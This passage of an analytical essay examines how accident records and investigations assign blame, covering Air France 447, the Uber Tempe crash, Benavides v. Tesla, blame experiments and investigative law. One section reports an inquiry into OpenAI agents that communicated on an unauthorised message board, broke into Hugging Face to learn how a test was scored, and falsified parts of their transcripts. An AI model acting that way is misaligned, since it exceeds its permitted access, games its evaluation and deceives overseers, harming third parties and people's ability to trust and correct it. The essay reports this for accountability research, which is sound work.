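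The stall warning then became misleading. The wings should have met the air at about 3 degrees, and a stall began at about 10. At 41 degrees, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the angle fell back into the range the computer accepted and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze, killing everyone on board.

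Search teams recovered the flight recorders from the ocean floor in 2011. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, published its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* in July 2012. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the report on a succession of events that began with inconsistent airspeed readings and included "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". According to Elish, the report also identified problems with training and with the feedback the aircraft gave the crew.

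American news organisations focused on the pilots. CNN reported in its headline that they had "failed to react swiftly". It waited until the second half of the article to mention that Airbus had recognised the icing problem and was beginning to replace the tubes, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall, but argues that the system had prepared them badly. People who mostly watch a machine get little practice at the task it performs, and then have to take over when conditions are worst. In 1986, an aviation expert promised that an earlier Airbus, the A320, would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". But alternate law removed stall protection just as the crew had to fly by hand.

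She also blames the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take control. By that standard, the autopilot on flight 447 had not malfunctioned, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could have failed.

### The acquittal and the conviction

French investigating judges dismissed the case against Airbus and Air France in 2019, but an appeal court sent it to trial in 2021. In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It found that Airbus had committed four acts of imprudence or negligence and Air France two, according to Firstpost's *France*. But it held that there was "no certain causal link" between these errors and the crash, according to DW's *France* (2023).

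On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter over the 2009 crash and fined each €225,000, the maximum. Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the court's finding that the companies were "solely and entirely responsible". The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred".

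The court published a list of the faults it found, *Les fautes retenues* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). The aircraft's recorders would not have captured most of them.

| Company | Fault found by the court | Could the flight recorders show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Did not provide a screen message explaining the failure in its first seconds | Only partly |
| Airbus | Had not introduced its stall recovery procedure before the accident | No |
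| Airbus | Classed the sensor failure as "major" rather than "dangerous", so the European regulator did not order corrective action | No |
| Airbus | Was slow to inform airlines about the sensor problem | No |
| Air France | Did not train crews properly for this situation | No |
| Air France | Learned too little from its crews' reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009 | No |

The court held that each fault had certainly, though indirectly, contributed to the deaths. It rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the crash and so broke the causal chain. For instance, it found that a general on-screen explanation of the failure would have allowed the crew to react properly.

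"Solely and entirely responsible" goes further than Elish does. The court did not rule out that the pilots had made errors, but Madec said that "nothing can be held against them". That makes more sense as a judgement about fault than as a claim that holding the nose up in a stall was not a mistake, which would be hard to accept. People can make a serious mistake without being to blame for it if nobody has trained them for the situation or told them what has happened.

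Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). Airbus pointed out in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the ruling contradicted both the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. Airways' *Air France, Airbus found guilty in AF447 crash* explains that the court will consider whether the judges applied the law correctly, without re-examining the facts. The court can uphold the conviction, annul it or order another trial. It has apparently not ruled yet.

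### Whether records push blame onto operators

Early coverage of flight 447 supports the claim that records lead people to blame operators. Flight recorders capture what a crew does and says, but not an earlier decision about how to classify a sensor failure. Someone with only the recordings could easily conclude that the sensors briefly failed and a pilot then crashed the aircraft.

The conviction is evidence against the claim in its general form. The appeal court also had records from before the flight, including crews' reports of earlier incidents, and these moved responsibility from the pilots to the companies. Not all the details of the flight counted against the pilots either. The pattern of stall warnings, for example, makes their confusion much easier to understand. The danger of misplaced blame comes mainly from reading a record of the final minutes without the records of earlier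 decisions.

But this correction took nearly 17 years, and the investigating judges and the first trial court had reached the opposite conclusion. Daniele Lamy, who leads an association of victims' families and lost her son in the crash, said the ruling had "rehabilitated" the pilots, who also died in it. An employee who loses a job over a mistaken approval is unlikely to get an eight-week trial with expert witnesses.

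### How an approval can mislead

The record of a person clicking "approve" is the part of an agent's log most likely to create a moral crumple zone. Elish describes a similar arrangement that Tesla proposed in 2015, in which a car in autonomous mode would change lanes only after the driver approved it by clicking the turn signal. This might make drivers check the road, but it would also make every lane change look like the driver's decision, however little time they had to check.

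In the online shop's log, staff member 12 approved the £85 refund at 10:04:40, 143 seconds after it went on hold. But the request may have waited in a queue for 135 of those seconds and been on the screen for only eight.

Suppose this employee receives 300 requests a day and, because of other work, has only one hour to deal with them, an average of 12 seconds each. Reading the complaint and looking at the customer's photograph takes 90 seconds. The employee can therefore check about 40 requests properly and must approve the other 260 almost unread.

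If 1% of the refunds are wrong, the employee will receive three wrong requests a day. Properly checking 40 requests will catch an average of 0.4 of the wrong ones, assuming that a glance at the others catches none. The remaining 2.6 will go through each day, or 52 in a month with 20 working days, all logged as approved by staff member 12.

The shop could instead raise its £50 approval threshold until only 40 refunds a day needed approval. The employee could check all of these properly. If mistakes were equally common in large and small refunds, the employee would still catch an average of 0.4 wrong refunds a day, and these would now be the expensive ones. The 260 smaller refunds would still go through without a proper check. On these figures, the £50 threshold protects the shop less well, and it puts an employee's name on 260 refunds a day that nobody has properly checked.

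*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* discusses a reviewer with a workload of 300 proposals a day. It treats the reviewer's approvals as evidence of badly designed oversight, and argues that a deployer that relies on such a reviewer has "designed for blame rather than for control". The EU's AI Act requires the deployer to provide human oversight as a safeguard, and EU data protection law holds the organisation accountable for how it handles personal data, whoever clicks "approve". The book acknowledges that no court has yet divided responsibility between the party an agent works for and the person who reviews its actions.

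An approval can also be evidence of real carelessness. Suppose staff member 12 had only three requests that day and plenty of time, but approved a £5,000 refund for an order clearly shown on the screen as £85. It would be fair to blame the employee. But the log entry would be "Staff member 12 approved A2" whether the employee had three requests or 300.

### Fields that would distinguish the two cases

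A few more fields would help an investigator tell an overloaded approver from a careless one. The values here are invented.

| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time the request appeared on the screen | 10:04:32 | The employee had it in view for eight seconds |
| Workload | 112 requests handled so far, 17 waiting | Whether the employee could have taken longer |
| Copy of the screen | "Refund £85?", with no complaint or photograph | Whether the employee had the necessary facts |
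| Steps needed to reject | Write a reason and phone the customer | Whether the design encouraged approval |
| Time target and who set it | 12 seconds, head of customer service | Who decided how thorough the checks could be |
| Recent rejection rate | Two of the last 1,000 requests | Whether approval had become automatic |

A rejection rate of 0.2% would be worrying if 1% of requests were wrong, but reasonable if the agent hardly ever made mistakes. The shop could have a second person thoroughly check a random sample of approved refunds to find out which was the case.

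Adding only some of these fields could make the log less fair. Eight seconds looks careless to a reader who does not know about the 17 waiting requests or the 12-second target. Timing employees this closely is also surveillance, and managers could use the figures to discipline anyone who worked slowly. The shop could reduce that risk by restricting access to individual timings unless somebody disputes a refund.

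But better records would not give the employee more time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* would correct the error in its own example at the planning stage, where it arose. Elish describes how Google went further, changing the direction of its self-driving car programme after deciding that it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a driver in difficult situations. For the shop, the equivalent would be to stop asking for approvals that nobody has time to consider, and to accept responsibility for the refunds its agent makes alone.

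### Experiments on blame

Elish's examples come from famous accidents, so they cannot show how often people blame operators too much. Experiments can test this more directly by changing one fact in a story and keeping the rest the same.

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) tested whether people get less blame for a bad result if they delegated the work to a machine. In 2019, 149 participants at a German university each solved ten logic puzzles. They then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's payment. The delegate was a person for one group and an algorithm for the other. The researchers had programmed the algorithm to make mistakes as often as the people in the room.

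Participants could also raise or lower the pay of the person who made this choice for them, by up to 40 units, or €4. They set an amount for each possible choice and result before learning what had happened. These were the average rewards when the result was bad:

| Alternative available | Reward for using own answers | Reward for delegating |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 7.29 | 8.26 |
| A machine | 8.53 | 12.96 |

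Delegating to a machine raised the reward by 4.43 units, or about 44 cents (p = 0.041), while delegating to a person made no significant difference. When the result was good, delegating made no significant difference in either group. Participants did not seem to exploit the effect, since the share who delegated to a machine (56%) was not significantly higher than the share who delegated to a person (46%).

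This is fairly weak evidence that people can avoid blame by delegating to machines, because the effect was small and only just significant. When those who delegated to a machine are compared directly with those who delegated to a person, their rewards differ by 4.7 units, which could easily be due to chance given how widely individual rewards varied. Feier and colleagues call the study exploratory and want others to repeat it in different settings.

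*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) reports larger studies of cars driven jointly by a human and a machine. In the first study, 786 Americans recruited online read about a car with a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to correct the main driver's mistakes. In every story, the car killed a pedestrian. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it, on scales up to 100, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

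When only one driver made a mistake, people treated humans and machines alike. A human who wrongly took control from a machine scored 87, and a machine that wrongly took control from a human scored 84. The results changed when the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in:

| Main driver | Second driver | Human's score | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|
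| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 73 | 57 |
| Machine | Machine | No human driver | About 68 for each machine |

The machines made the same mistake in all three cars, but their scores were 11 to 15 points lower when they shared control with a human. A second study, with 779 people, found a similar drop. A fully autonomous car scored 76 and its human passenger 33, although the passenger had no part in driving. The difference between humans and machines disappeared in a third study, in which 973 people read about dilemmas where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. The effect may therefore depend on both drivers having clearly made a mistake.

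These results are good evidence for part of Elish's theory, because having a human present reduced the blame on the machine even though the machine behaved the same way. They do not show that the human received too much blame, since the human had also made a mistake. Awad and colleagues worry that juries could be too lenient with car manufacturers in such cases.

The people in the two papers had different roles. Feier and colleagues studied someone who chose to delegate to a machine, much as a deployer does, and who was blamed less as a result. In the other paper, the human second driver was more like an approver, and having that person in the car reduced the blame on the machine. If both effects carry over to AI agents, using a machine would reduce the blame on the deployer and having an approver would reduce the blame on the machine, but neither effect would reduce the blame on the approver.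 This is only a guess, since neither paper tested a company that had put an employee in the approver's position.

Explanations might also shift blame. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) argues that when an algorithm explains a decision afterwards, people may see it as an actor with its own reasons, and therefore as something they can blame. The reaction to the PocketOS confession fits this idea. However, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, found in experiments that an AI system's explainability did not affect how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users.

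*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports more recent experiments in which adding a developer to the story lowered people's ratings of the human user's part in a harm but hardly affected their ratings of the AI. The drop was significant when the AI had a medium level of agency and smaller when it had a low level. Participants also judged a developer that ignored the results of safety evaluations for profit much as they judged one that had not run any. If the public generally reacts this way, a company would not escape blame by skipping safety evaluations.

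These experiments measured how people respond to delegation, shared control, explanations and the presence of a developer, but none tested logs. The 2026 result suggests that naming the manager who set the 12-second target would reduce the blame on staff member 12. Researchers could test this by giving half the participants the shop's original approval entry and the other half the same entry with the additional fields. Both groups would then divide the blame for a wrong refund among the employee, the shop and the agent's developer.

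## How accident investigators separate cause from blame

Air accident investigators avoid blaming the wrong person by not assigning blame at all. They follow Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation. The current edition is *Annex 13 Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. According to ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015), the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and any proceedings over blame or liability must be separate from it. Courts can still decide who was at fault, as French judges did after the crash of Air France 447.

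The country where the accident happened appoints an investigator in charge. IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a chart from the international pilots' federation, gives 30 days for a preliminary report and 12 months for a public final report. If the investigators need longer, they publish a statement on each anniversary. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that a country whose citizens died can send an expert. The expert may visit the scene and see the facts that investigators release, but someone harmed by an AI agent has no equivalent right to send an expert.

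The main argument for this approach is that people speak more freely if nobody will use their words against them. If the pharmacy's duty engineer fears losing her job for closing the alert on 19 May, she has good reason not to mention it. Investigators who never hear about it may then recommend the wrong repair. *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety* adds that the no-blame rule and investigators' independence together give investigators the chance to review crucial evidence. The benefit is hard to measure because nobody can count the admissions that people would otherwise have withheld.

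### What victims can use in court

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident and significant accidents in other kinds of transport. It cannot fine anyone, and its *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) describes it as an independent federal agency that determines probable causes and recommends safety improvements.

Congress has also barred the use of any part of a Board accident report in a civil action for damages over a matter the report mentions, under section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code. The bar applies to both sides, so an airline can't use a favourable report to defend itself. The section does not mention criminal trials.

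Federal regulations narrow this bar. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) separates the Board's accident report, which contains the probable cause, from the factual report, which contains the results of the investigator's work. Under that definition, only the accident report is inadmissible. Alan Armstrong Law, an aviation law firm, contrasts this definition with section 1154(b), which keeps every part of a Board report out of evidence and does not mention a separate factual report.

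The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) places related limits on testimony by the Board's staff, partly to preserve the Board's impartiality and to avoid spending public money on other people's lawsuits. Fairness is another argument for the bar, because a jury might defer to the Board's opinion on the cause even though it is not the result of a trial. If the opinion could decide a claim worth millions, companies would probably fight the investigation as hard as they fight lawsuits.

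Keeping a board's conclusions out of court puts much of the burden on victims. Suppose a board investigated the pharmacy under the same rules and named the use of yesterday's copy as the probable cause of the wrong doses. The 28 patients could not show a court that conclusion. They could use the log, but they would need their own engineer to explain it. If the engineer cost £50,000, the patients could share the expense out of claims worth £140,000 in total, but one patient suing alone with a £5,000 claim could not afford it.

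Recordings of the crew have separate protection. An airliner carries a flight data recorder, which stores measurements such as airspeed, and a cockpit voice recorder, which stores what the crew say. U.S. law (*49 USC 1114*) generally forbids the Board to release voice or video recordings from the cockpit. It also protects some safety information that people volunteer outside an investigation, if releasing it would discourage others from coming forward.

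Under the U.S. Code's *Discovery and use of cockpit and surface vehicle recordings and transcripts*, a party to a lawsuit generally cannot demand the unreleased parts of a cockpit transcript. A judge can allow access to them after a private review if the party needs them for a fair trial, but must restrict their use to that case.

Aviation's distinction between flight data and cockpit conversation is a useful model for agents' logs. Tool calls resemble flight data, and most can be disclosed without harming anyone's privacy or candour. A chain of thought may look more like cockpit conversation, but a model has no career that disclosure could harm. The case for confidentiality is stronger for records about the people around the agent, such as an interview with an engineer or an employee's refund approval times. A deployer could not easily justify withholding its tool calls by citing aviation's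 rules.

### From a record to a list of causes

Investigators usually begin with a timeline. They combine records from different sources and correct for differences between clocks. If the pharmacy's clock ran a minute ahead of the database company's, a refusal could appear to come before the request that caused it.

Investigators then compare the timeline with design documents to see whether each part did what its makers intended. At the pharmacy, they would find that the agent had followed its rules. They could then interview the people who wrote those rules to learn what they knew and which alternatives they considered.

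The next step is to decide which of these conditions were causes. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, suggest a test called NESS, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. In the pharmacy case, one such set has four elements:

- requests arrived faster than 60 a minute
- the pharmacy limited lookups to 60 a minute
- the agent used the copy when it reached the limit
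- some prescriptions had changed since the copy was made

Together, these were enough to produce wrong doses. If any one had been missing, the others would not have been enough, so each was a cause. Porter and colleagues deliberately look for "a cause" rather than "the cause", which avoids an argument over the most important one.

The test does not identify who should answer for the harm. A patient's doctor helped cause a wrong dose by changing the prescription, but did nothing wrong. Porter and colleagues therefore treat the duties attached to a person's role as a separate question. They propose that a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available and compatible with the person's other duties. A 90-second check would not be achievable for an approver who had only 12 seconds, through no fault of the approver.

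### Keeping the last log entry from becoming the cause

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that accidents come from combinations of factors and can happen even when no individual component has failed. They draw on the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson, who helped to develop the field of systems safety. Systems safety can help readers of a log avoid assuming that the last event before the harm caused it, which is an easy mistake to make because a log presents events in order.

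Leveson's accident model, STAMP, treats safety as a matter of control. An investigator identifies who or what was supposed to keep the system within safe limits, what information each had, and why their actions seemed reasonable at the time. The investigator then looks for missing instructions and missing feedback between them. For the pharmacy, the analysis might look like this, with some details invented:

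| Controller | Safe limit to maintain | Information available | Missing control or feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Fill orders from current records | Whether each lookup succeeded | A rule to wait |
| Duty engineer | Investigate repeated excess requests | Four minutes over the limit, no complaints | A warning that the agent was using old records |
| Operations manager | End use of the copy after 30 April | The date on the waiver | A setting that enforced the date |
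| Head of IT | Provide enough lookups | The price of a higher limit | An estimate of the harm from old records |

Only the first row includes the log's last event. The other rows list people who could have prevented the harm earlier and suggest different fixes, such as an automatic end date for the waiver.

Kroll and colleagues use the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 as an example. A rubber seal failed in cold weather, but people in several teams at NASA and its contractors already knew about the danger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how the organisation had come to accept warning signs, a process she called the "normalization of deviance". A record of only the launch would have supported the simpler explanation that a seal failed.

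Systems methods can also make responsibility harder to assign. An investigator can always add another controller, and a company might use a long list of factors to suggest that everyone was slightly responsible and nobody was at fault. The usual assumption that people acted in good faith helps investigators understand a mistake, but it could lead them to excuse somebody who knowingly ignored a danger. The table avoids some of these problems by connecting each person to a particular control and the information they had. A court can then decide whether they should have done more.

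### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's automated driving system, with an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The Board's 2019 report reconstructed what the system detected and did:

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the system recorded |
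|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects Herzberg; the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The classification changes several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | The system classifies her as a bicycle, but does not predict that she will enter the car's path |
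| 1.5 | 44 mph | The system classifies her as an unknown object partly in its path and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | The system classifies her as a bicycle fully in its path; steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40 mph | The delay ends; the system sounds an alert and begins to slow down |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

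Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. A reader who saw only the end of this record could conclude that a bicycle appeared in front of the car and the driver reacted too late.

The earlier entries make that conclusion hard to defend. Uber's system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, enough to stop the car from 45 mph (about 20 metres per second) in 20²/(2 × 7), or about 29 metres. The car was roughly 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the crash. Even allowing a moment for the brakes to take effect, it could have stopped in time if the system had correctly predicted Herzberg's path.

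The design documents showed that Uber had not designed the system to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. Each time the system changed its classification of an object, it stopped using the object's earlier movements to predict its path. So although Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, the system repeatedly treated her as a newly detected object.

Uber had added the one-second delay because the system produced false alarms, and braking hard for an imaginary obstacle is dangerous. Uber meant the delay to give the system time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. If even maximum braking could not prevent a collision, the system would slow the car only gradually. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 22 metres away and needed about 27 metres to stop. In theory, immediate full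 braking would have reduced the speed at impact to about 17 mph, though real brakes take time to build up force.

Other important decisions could not have appeared in a record of those few seconds:

| Decision by Uber | Evidence that could reveal it |
|---|---|
| Turn off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving | Design documents and vehicle settings |
| Use one operator per car instead of two, from autumn 2017 | Staffing records and interviews |
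| Seldom check the video of operators at work | Company records and interviews |
| Test on public roads without a formal safety plan | Company documents, or their absence |

Volvo simulated the crash with its own braking system active. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, so the results deserve some caution, but they suggest that turning the system off mattered a great deal.

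Records also contradicted what Vasquez told investigators. She said that she had been watching the driving system's display and had not used her phones before the crash. Data from a streaming service showed that a television programme was playing on her phone, and video from inside the car showed her repeatedly looking down. She looked back at the road about a second before the impact. Her lawyers later said that she had been listening to the programme, not watching it.

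The Board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed them to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

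The Board called one cause the probable cause and the others contributing factors, which is close to the ranking that systems methods try to avoid. That ranking is open to question. People who watch a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention, so Uber had reason to expect some operators to become distracted. Vasquez still had a clear duty to watch the road, and nothing forced her to look away. Under the NESS test, her distraction and Uber's failure to guard against it were both causes.

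The criminal cases were even more lopsided. In March 2019, eight months before the Board adopted its report, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash. The public record contains a detailed account of Uber's design choices, but only the operator was convicted of a crime.

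### The inquiry into OpenAI's agents

An inquiry in August 2026 examined the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, the incident behind California's suit. It had much more evidence about what the agents did than about the company running them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the inquiry, conducted by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI did not pay METR but provided about $400,000 of free access to its models for the analysis.

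The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They and the company agreed on seven questions to investigate, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the effect of the test. OpenAI asked for the question about the test's effect and set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July.

The first two visits relied on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. To check how complete these were, the investigators used a copy of a message board where the agents had communicated without permission. They took a random sample of messages and looked for the agents that had written them. They could find the agents behind only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

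OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 more transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and probably identified who wrote another six. Many transcripts still had gaps, so the investigators concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

The same check would be useful in any investigation of an agent's log, since the investigators could tell how much they were missing only from a separate record. On the third visit, when they had a fuller set of transcripts, they also learned that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

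The timeline was less precise than the one in Tempe. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the action times from moments when an agent happened to see the current time. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest error was about nine hours.

The transcripts still showed that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of unintended flaws in the test, which pushed them to look for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, and their reasoning showed that they knew this was outside their assignment. Many were trying to get around a check that OpenAI had not built.

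These findings point to conditions that people had set, including the flawed tasks and shared software that did not keep agents apart. However, the agreed questions excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how good its own investigation was and how the behaviour arose in training. A comparable report on the Tempe crash would have covered the car's last six seconds but would have had to leave out Uber's safety culture.

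*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes some of what lay outside those questions. An OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board in late May, another team found related activity on 27 June, and an outage on the board triggered a security incident on 5 July. The main attack came on 11 July, and OpenAI took another week to work out what had happened. These warnings are like the pharmacy's alert on 19 May, and they are more useful for judging the company's responsibility than most of the agents' messages are.

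METR had proposed broader access for such inquiries in July, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The table compares that proposal with the access the investigators received.

| Access METR had proposed | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | Could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents |
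| See complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, with some gaps |
| Interview staff | Spoke with nine researchers in some depth |
| Search the training data | Questions about training were out of scope |
| Retrain models without parts of the data, if possible | Not part of the inquiry |

OpenAI said it had deactivated the unreleased model and that even its own researchers could not use it. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had attacked another company, but it meant the investigators could not rerun the model under different conditions to test what had caused its behaviour.

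The investigators had too much material to read by hand in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR reports that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. The investigators did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public, apart from a general description of the inquiry's terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state at the start of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that wanting to encourage companies to invite outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

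OpenAI deserves credit for letting the investigators in and for inviting them back when they found gaps. Without its cooperation, the public would probably know far less. But Jackson and Ford are right that a company with a strong interest in the result chose who would investigate and what they could see. Investigators who depend on a company's invitation have less freedom than those who can demand records.

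### Investigators with legal powers

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) want a federal body modelled on the Board. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) quotes their argument that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct. The new body could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and work with outside experts such as METR. Arnold said in a separate LawAI statement that voluntary reports from AI companies had proved insufficient.

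Some in the AI industry support the comparison with aviation. The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named the Board and the Federal Aviation Administration as models. He also said that "some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology". That is probably true of the industry as a whole, but any particular accident may still be avoidable. The Board investigates what could have prevented each crash, even though some aircraft will crash.

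Campaigners have been more willing to assign blame. Public interest groups told Congress in a July letter that OpenAI's own choices about its system and the design of the test led to the Hugging Face incident, according to FedScoop. In Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (2026), they argued that voluntary alliances between companies cannot provide real accountability. METR's findings about the flawed test later gave some support to the groups' account of the cause, but they had reached it before any independent investigator reported.

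Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that the Republican senator Josh Hawley was investigating the breach. Later that month, METR's president stressed to Hawley's subcommittee that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). A hearing can let senators question executives, but senators also have political reasons to find someone to blame.

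A bill in the House of Representatives, H.R. 9477, would combine confidential reporting with legal powers. According to a summary by the bill tracker PolicyRisk, material that a developer created only to prepare an incident report could not be used against the developer in civil, criminal or administrative cases. This protection is broader than the bar on the Board's reports, which covers only claims for damages. Ordinary logs would presumably remain available as evidence, since developers create them for other purposes. But a developer might put its most revealing analysis in the protected report and write little down elsewhere.

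The same official could issue subpoenas and, after a hearing, impose civil penalties. That would weaken the separation Annex 13 requires, because staff would be giving a candid account to an agency that could later fine their employer. The Board avoids this problem by leaving enforcement to others.

There are other objections to an investigator with legal powers. Companies worry about trade secrets and about answering several agencies at once. Jackson and Ford warn that government control has its own pitfalls and that nobody yet agrees on how outside monitoring should work. Investigations are also slow. The Board took 20 months to report on Tempe, and an AI company might replace its models several times in that period. Early factual reports, like those in aviation, would help.

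Arnold and Llerena would limit investigations to incidents that meet clear triggers, protect some confidential information and give one agency priority. Those limits answer part of the companies' case, but the triggers would be hard to write. A plane crash is an obvious trigger. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, but few of those would justify a national inquiry. The pharmacy's 28 wrong doses might not qualify either, and the patients would then have to get the records from the pharmacy themselves.

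## Who controls the record and who must prove what

If the pharmacy's patients sue, most of the evidence about their wrong doses will be on the pharmacy's computers. The pharmacy decides how long to keep its log, reads it first and knows what each entry means. Legislators and courts can offset that advantage by requiring an organisation to keep its records, ordering it to hand them over, or allowing a ruling against it if it cannot produce them.

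The organisation that holds the record can be the defendant, as in a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, or the accuser, as when the British Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida. He was using Autopilot, a system that controls speed and steering while the driver is supposed to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

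Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, traced what happened to the car's data. Right after the crash, the car sent Tesla's servers a "collision snapshot" showing what its cameras had detected. The servers confirmed receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. An Autopilot engineer testified that somebody at Tesla had probably deleted the servers' copy.

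Two months later, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the unit that held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

For years, Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the snapshot. In 2024 their lawyers got the computers back from the Florida Highway Patrol and brought in a hacker known for recovering data from wrecked Teslas. Tesla suggested switching the unit on to see what it contained. The hacker refused, because starting it could set off software updates and destroy the evidence. He worked from an exact copy of its memory and within minutes found the data and confirmation that Tesla had received it.

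Tesla then told the court that the data had been on its own servers all along, which is hard to reconcile with the engineer's testimony. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, said the company had been "clumsy" but had hidden nothing. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to repay what the plaintiffs had spent retrieving it.

The hacker turned the snapshot into a video. It showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, while planning a path straight through the SUV. At 62 mph a car covers 91 feet a second, so these detections came roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact.

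Both sides relied on this video. Smith argued that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Both arguments could be right. An attentive driver would probably have seen the end of the road much earlier, and the car still drove towards people it had detected.

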